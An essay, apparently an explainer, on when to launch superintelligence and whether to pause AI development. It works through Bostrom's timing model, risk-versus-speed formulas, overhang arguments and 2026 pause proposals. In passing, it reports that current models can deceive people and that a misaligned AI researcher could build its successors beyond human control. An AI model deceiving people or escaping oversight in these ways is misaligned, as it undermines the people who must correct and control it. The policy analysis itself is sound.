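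The short wait in the 20% case depends heavily on the assumption that people would live 1,400 years after a successful launch. If a launch only raised remaining life from 40 years to 60, the same formula would give a wait of nearly eleven years instead of eight months. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. When he assumes that each extra year counts for less than the one before, that near years count for more than distant ones, and that life after the launch is twice as good, the wait in the 20% case is 1.1 years.

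The best launch date also differs from person to person. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, someone with ten years left to live should accept a risk of up to 48%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it falls to 13%. The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a patient decides only for himself, while a launch would impose one person's preferred odds on everyone. Bostrom acknowledges the conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off, who include the old and the sick, favours an earlier date.

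### Saving the pause for the end

Safety work may go faster once researchers can study the dangerous system itself. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore includes a model with two phases, before and after artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the risk a year until then. Once AGI exists, the work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, then slows to 5% again.

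If the risk today is 20%, the best plan in this scenario is to pause for about nine months after AGI arrives. If people could also choose when it arrives, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk would fall by nearly half during that pause, and AGI would still launch 3.7 years earlier than on the original schedule with no pause.

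The 70% and 25% rates are assumptions. Anthropic's experiments with automated safety researchers give them some support, but only for failures that existing tests can measure. The plan also requires a company or government to stop just when its system has become most valuable, and to keep rivals from launching their own systems in the meantime.

### When future generations count

Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says that any overall judgement would have to include other considerations. His earlier essay, "Astronomical Waste", gives the best-known argument for counting future generations. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, which opposes that argument, summarizes it as follows. Faster progress might save billions of lives at best, but human extinction would prevent a future that could contain far more than 10²³ lives. On those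 figures, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh the lives lost to a long delay.

For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the reason not to wait is the chance that something other than AI wipes everyone out first, rather than the deaths of individuals in the meantime. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year and a successful launch would remove it. Setting m₀ to 0.001 and m₁ to zero in the timing formula then means launching when the risk from AI has fallen to 0.9%. If that risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait is 29 years instead of eight months.

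A person can reject the figure of 10²³ and still think that future people matter somewhat. The best wait would then be somewhere between the two, and probably much longer than eight months, provided the delay itself doesn't create new dangers.

### Does faster progress add to the danger?

A delay could raise the risk of extinction if the present level of technology is itself dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show this with a simple change of variables. Let A be the level of technology, Ȧ the speed at which it rises, and δ the danger of an existential catastrophe per year. If the danger depends only on the level, the total over all future time is

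X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ (δ(A)/Ȧ) dA

and the probability of surviving forever is e^(−X). The first integral adds up danger year by year, and the second adds it up level by level. In the second, the danger at each level is divided by the speed, because a civilisation that moves twice as fast spends half as long there.

Suppose people need 20 years to get through a stage of technology that carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, and are safe afterwards. Their chance of surviving is 82%. If they moved twice as fast and the yearly risk stayed the same, they would be exposed for only 10 years, and their chance would be 90%. If they stopped partway for good, the probability of a catastrophe would approach 100% over time.

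The danger may instead come from making discoveries, for example from switching on an AI system that nobody fully understands. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this with

δ = Ȧ^ζ × f(A)

where f(A) is how dangerous the discoveries at level A are, and ζ is how strongly the danger depends on speed. The total becomes

X = ∫ Ȧ^(ζ−1) × f(A) dA

When ζ is 1, speed does not affect the total risk. People make the same risky discoveries either way, and going faster only brings those discoveries closer together in time. The table applies this to the example above.

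| Source of the danger | ζ | Survival at normal speed | Survival at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the technology | 0 | 82% | 90% |
| Each new discovery | 1 | 82% | 82% |
| Discoveries that are riskier when rushed | 2 | 82% | 67% |

Acceleration can be disastrous, however, if safeguards improve at a fixed pace no matter how fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which danger rises in proportion to technology but safeguards divide it by (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the risk summed over all future time is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the sum is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

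Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if a government sets safety policy optimally, faster growth would probably lower the total risk or leave it unchanged. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Faster growth therefore brings better safeguards sooner.

AI policy is not close to that ideal. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing progress deliberately, because those tools don't yet exist. Much of the risk they describe would come from new systems that advance faster than people's ability to control them. The bottom row of the table and the example of lagging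 safeguards are therefore more relevant to AI than the top row, though a long delay would still leave people exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and existing AI systems.

### Is a later year worth more?

Slowing down now may cause faster progress afterwards. If companies stop training large models while chips keep improving, AI capabilities can jump suddenly when training resumes. People in the field call this unused potential an overhang, and some have argued for using it up early, even if this speeds up AI development.

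*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI company Conjecture, opposes that reasoning. It argues that removing an overhang is the same as advancing capabilities, and that a small push near the start of an exponential curve has large effects later because growth compounds.

The second argument is partly wrong, as a critic points out in the discussion below *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. If capability grows exponentially, a discovery that doubles it today also doubles it at every later date, so the absolute gain keeps growing, but each level of capability arrives only one doubling time sooner. With the simplest hyperbolic growth, a doubling halves the time left before the curve becomes infinite, so it removes five years if ten are left but only one if two are left. Conjecture's warning about early pushes is therefore much stronger if AI progress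 speeds itself up.

Paul Christiano, whose views the post criticises, replied with a calculation about the value of time. Suppose somebody makes AI look a year more advanced than it otherwise would. Investment, chip production and the training of new researchers still take time, so dangerous AI might arrive only half a year sooner. People lose a year at today's level of AI and get half a year back at a more advanced level. In units of one present year, the net effect is

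f × v − 1

where f is the fraction of the year that comes back and v is how much more a later year is worth than a present one. With f at one half, the effect is zero when v is 2. If a later year is worth four times as much, speeding up gains the equivalent of one present year.

Christiano had reasons to think v was large. Governments and companies invest more in safety as danger becomes visible, and he thought most of the safety community's work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to a catastrophe. Even so, he believed faster progress had probably been harmful since about the release of GPT-3 in 2020. He thought it might have been better if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, because that would have left more time between the first capable language models and dangerous ones.

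A one-year pause now that leaves half a year less for safety work later is worthwhile if time later is less than twice as valuable as time now. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar judgement about timing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the dangers of AI with the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could now greatly reduce the risk, because current models can act as agents and deceive people.

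If AI can fully automate AI research within a year or so, there is little time left when a pause would be more valuable than it is now. If that point is ten years away, a pause now might use up political support that people will need later.

### The call for a pause

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI, because it now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to make such a system pursue what people intend, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They think China could probably steal the training method. They would prefer an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. In July the group had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First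 look* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that his company, Anthropic, would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic earns its money from AI models, so the last two arguments need careful examination, but the first would apply to any country that paused alone.

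One proposed measure is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much delay this would cause if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. He also estimates the delay from the 14-day version that Anthropic has agreed to try.

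| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians with wide margins of error. In the group's model, delaying the main training run by six weeks while research continues would set dangerous capabilities back much less, by only two or three days.

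Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, the United States would need China's agreement. He would have the United States pause first, to gain time and to show China that it is serious about an agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

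Whether a slowdown should last "a year or two" or "many years" depends largely on how quickly safety work reduces the risk and what level of risk is acceptable. To cut a 20% risk to 1% in two years, researchers would have to remove about 78% of the remaining risk each year. Removing 50% a year would take more than four years, and removing 10% a year would take 28. AI agents have so far worked that fast only on measurable problems, which favours planning for a slowdown longer than two years.

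A separate objection to slowing down concerns enforcement. At a conference on 18 November, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, proposed an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as those that predict protein structures. Under his proposal, companies could keep selling access to existing models and use the pause to make them more reliable and secure. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

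Hodak's objection is weak at first but gets stronger the longer a pause lasts. The largest training runs need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. But if better chips and algorithms made training ten times cheaper every year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million after three years, and inspectors would have to watch far more computers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes an extreme case, in which a pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware and nobody can control it any more. Bostrom also warns that an exemption for national security could push development into military programmes, and that a temporary pause could become permanent.

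Hendrycks's version would probably also create an overhang, since companies that still sell access to their models have good reason to keep buying chips. If the computing capacity added each quarter kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about six times larger after two years, and the first new models could be a bigger jump than any before. Lifland favours limiting the computation that companies use for AI research, which would also slow the discovery of better algorithms. Chips would still accumulate, so the limits would have to rise gradually at the end to avoid a jump.
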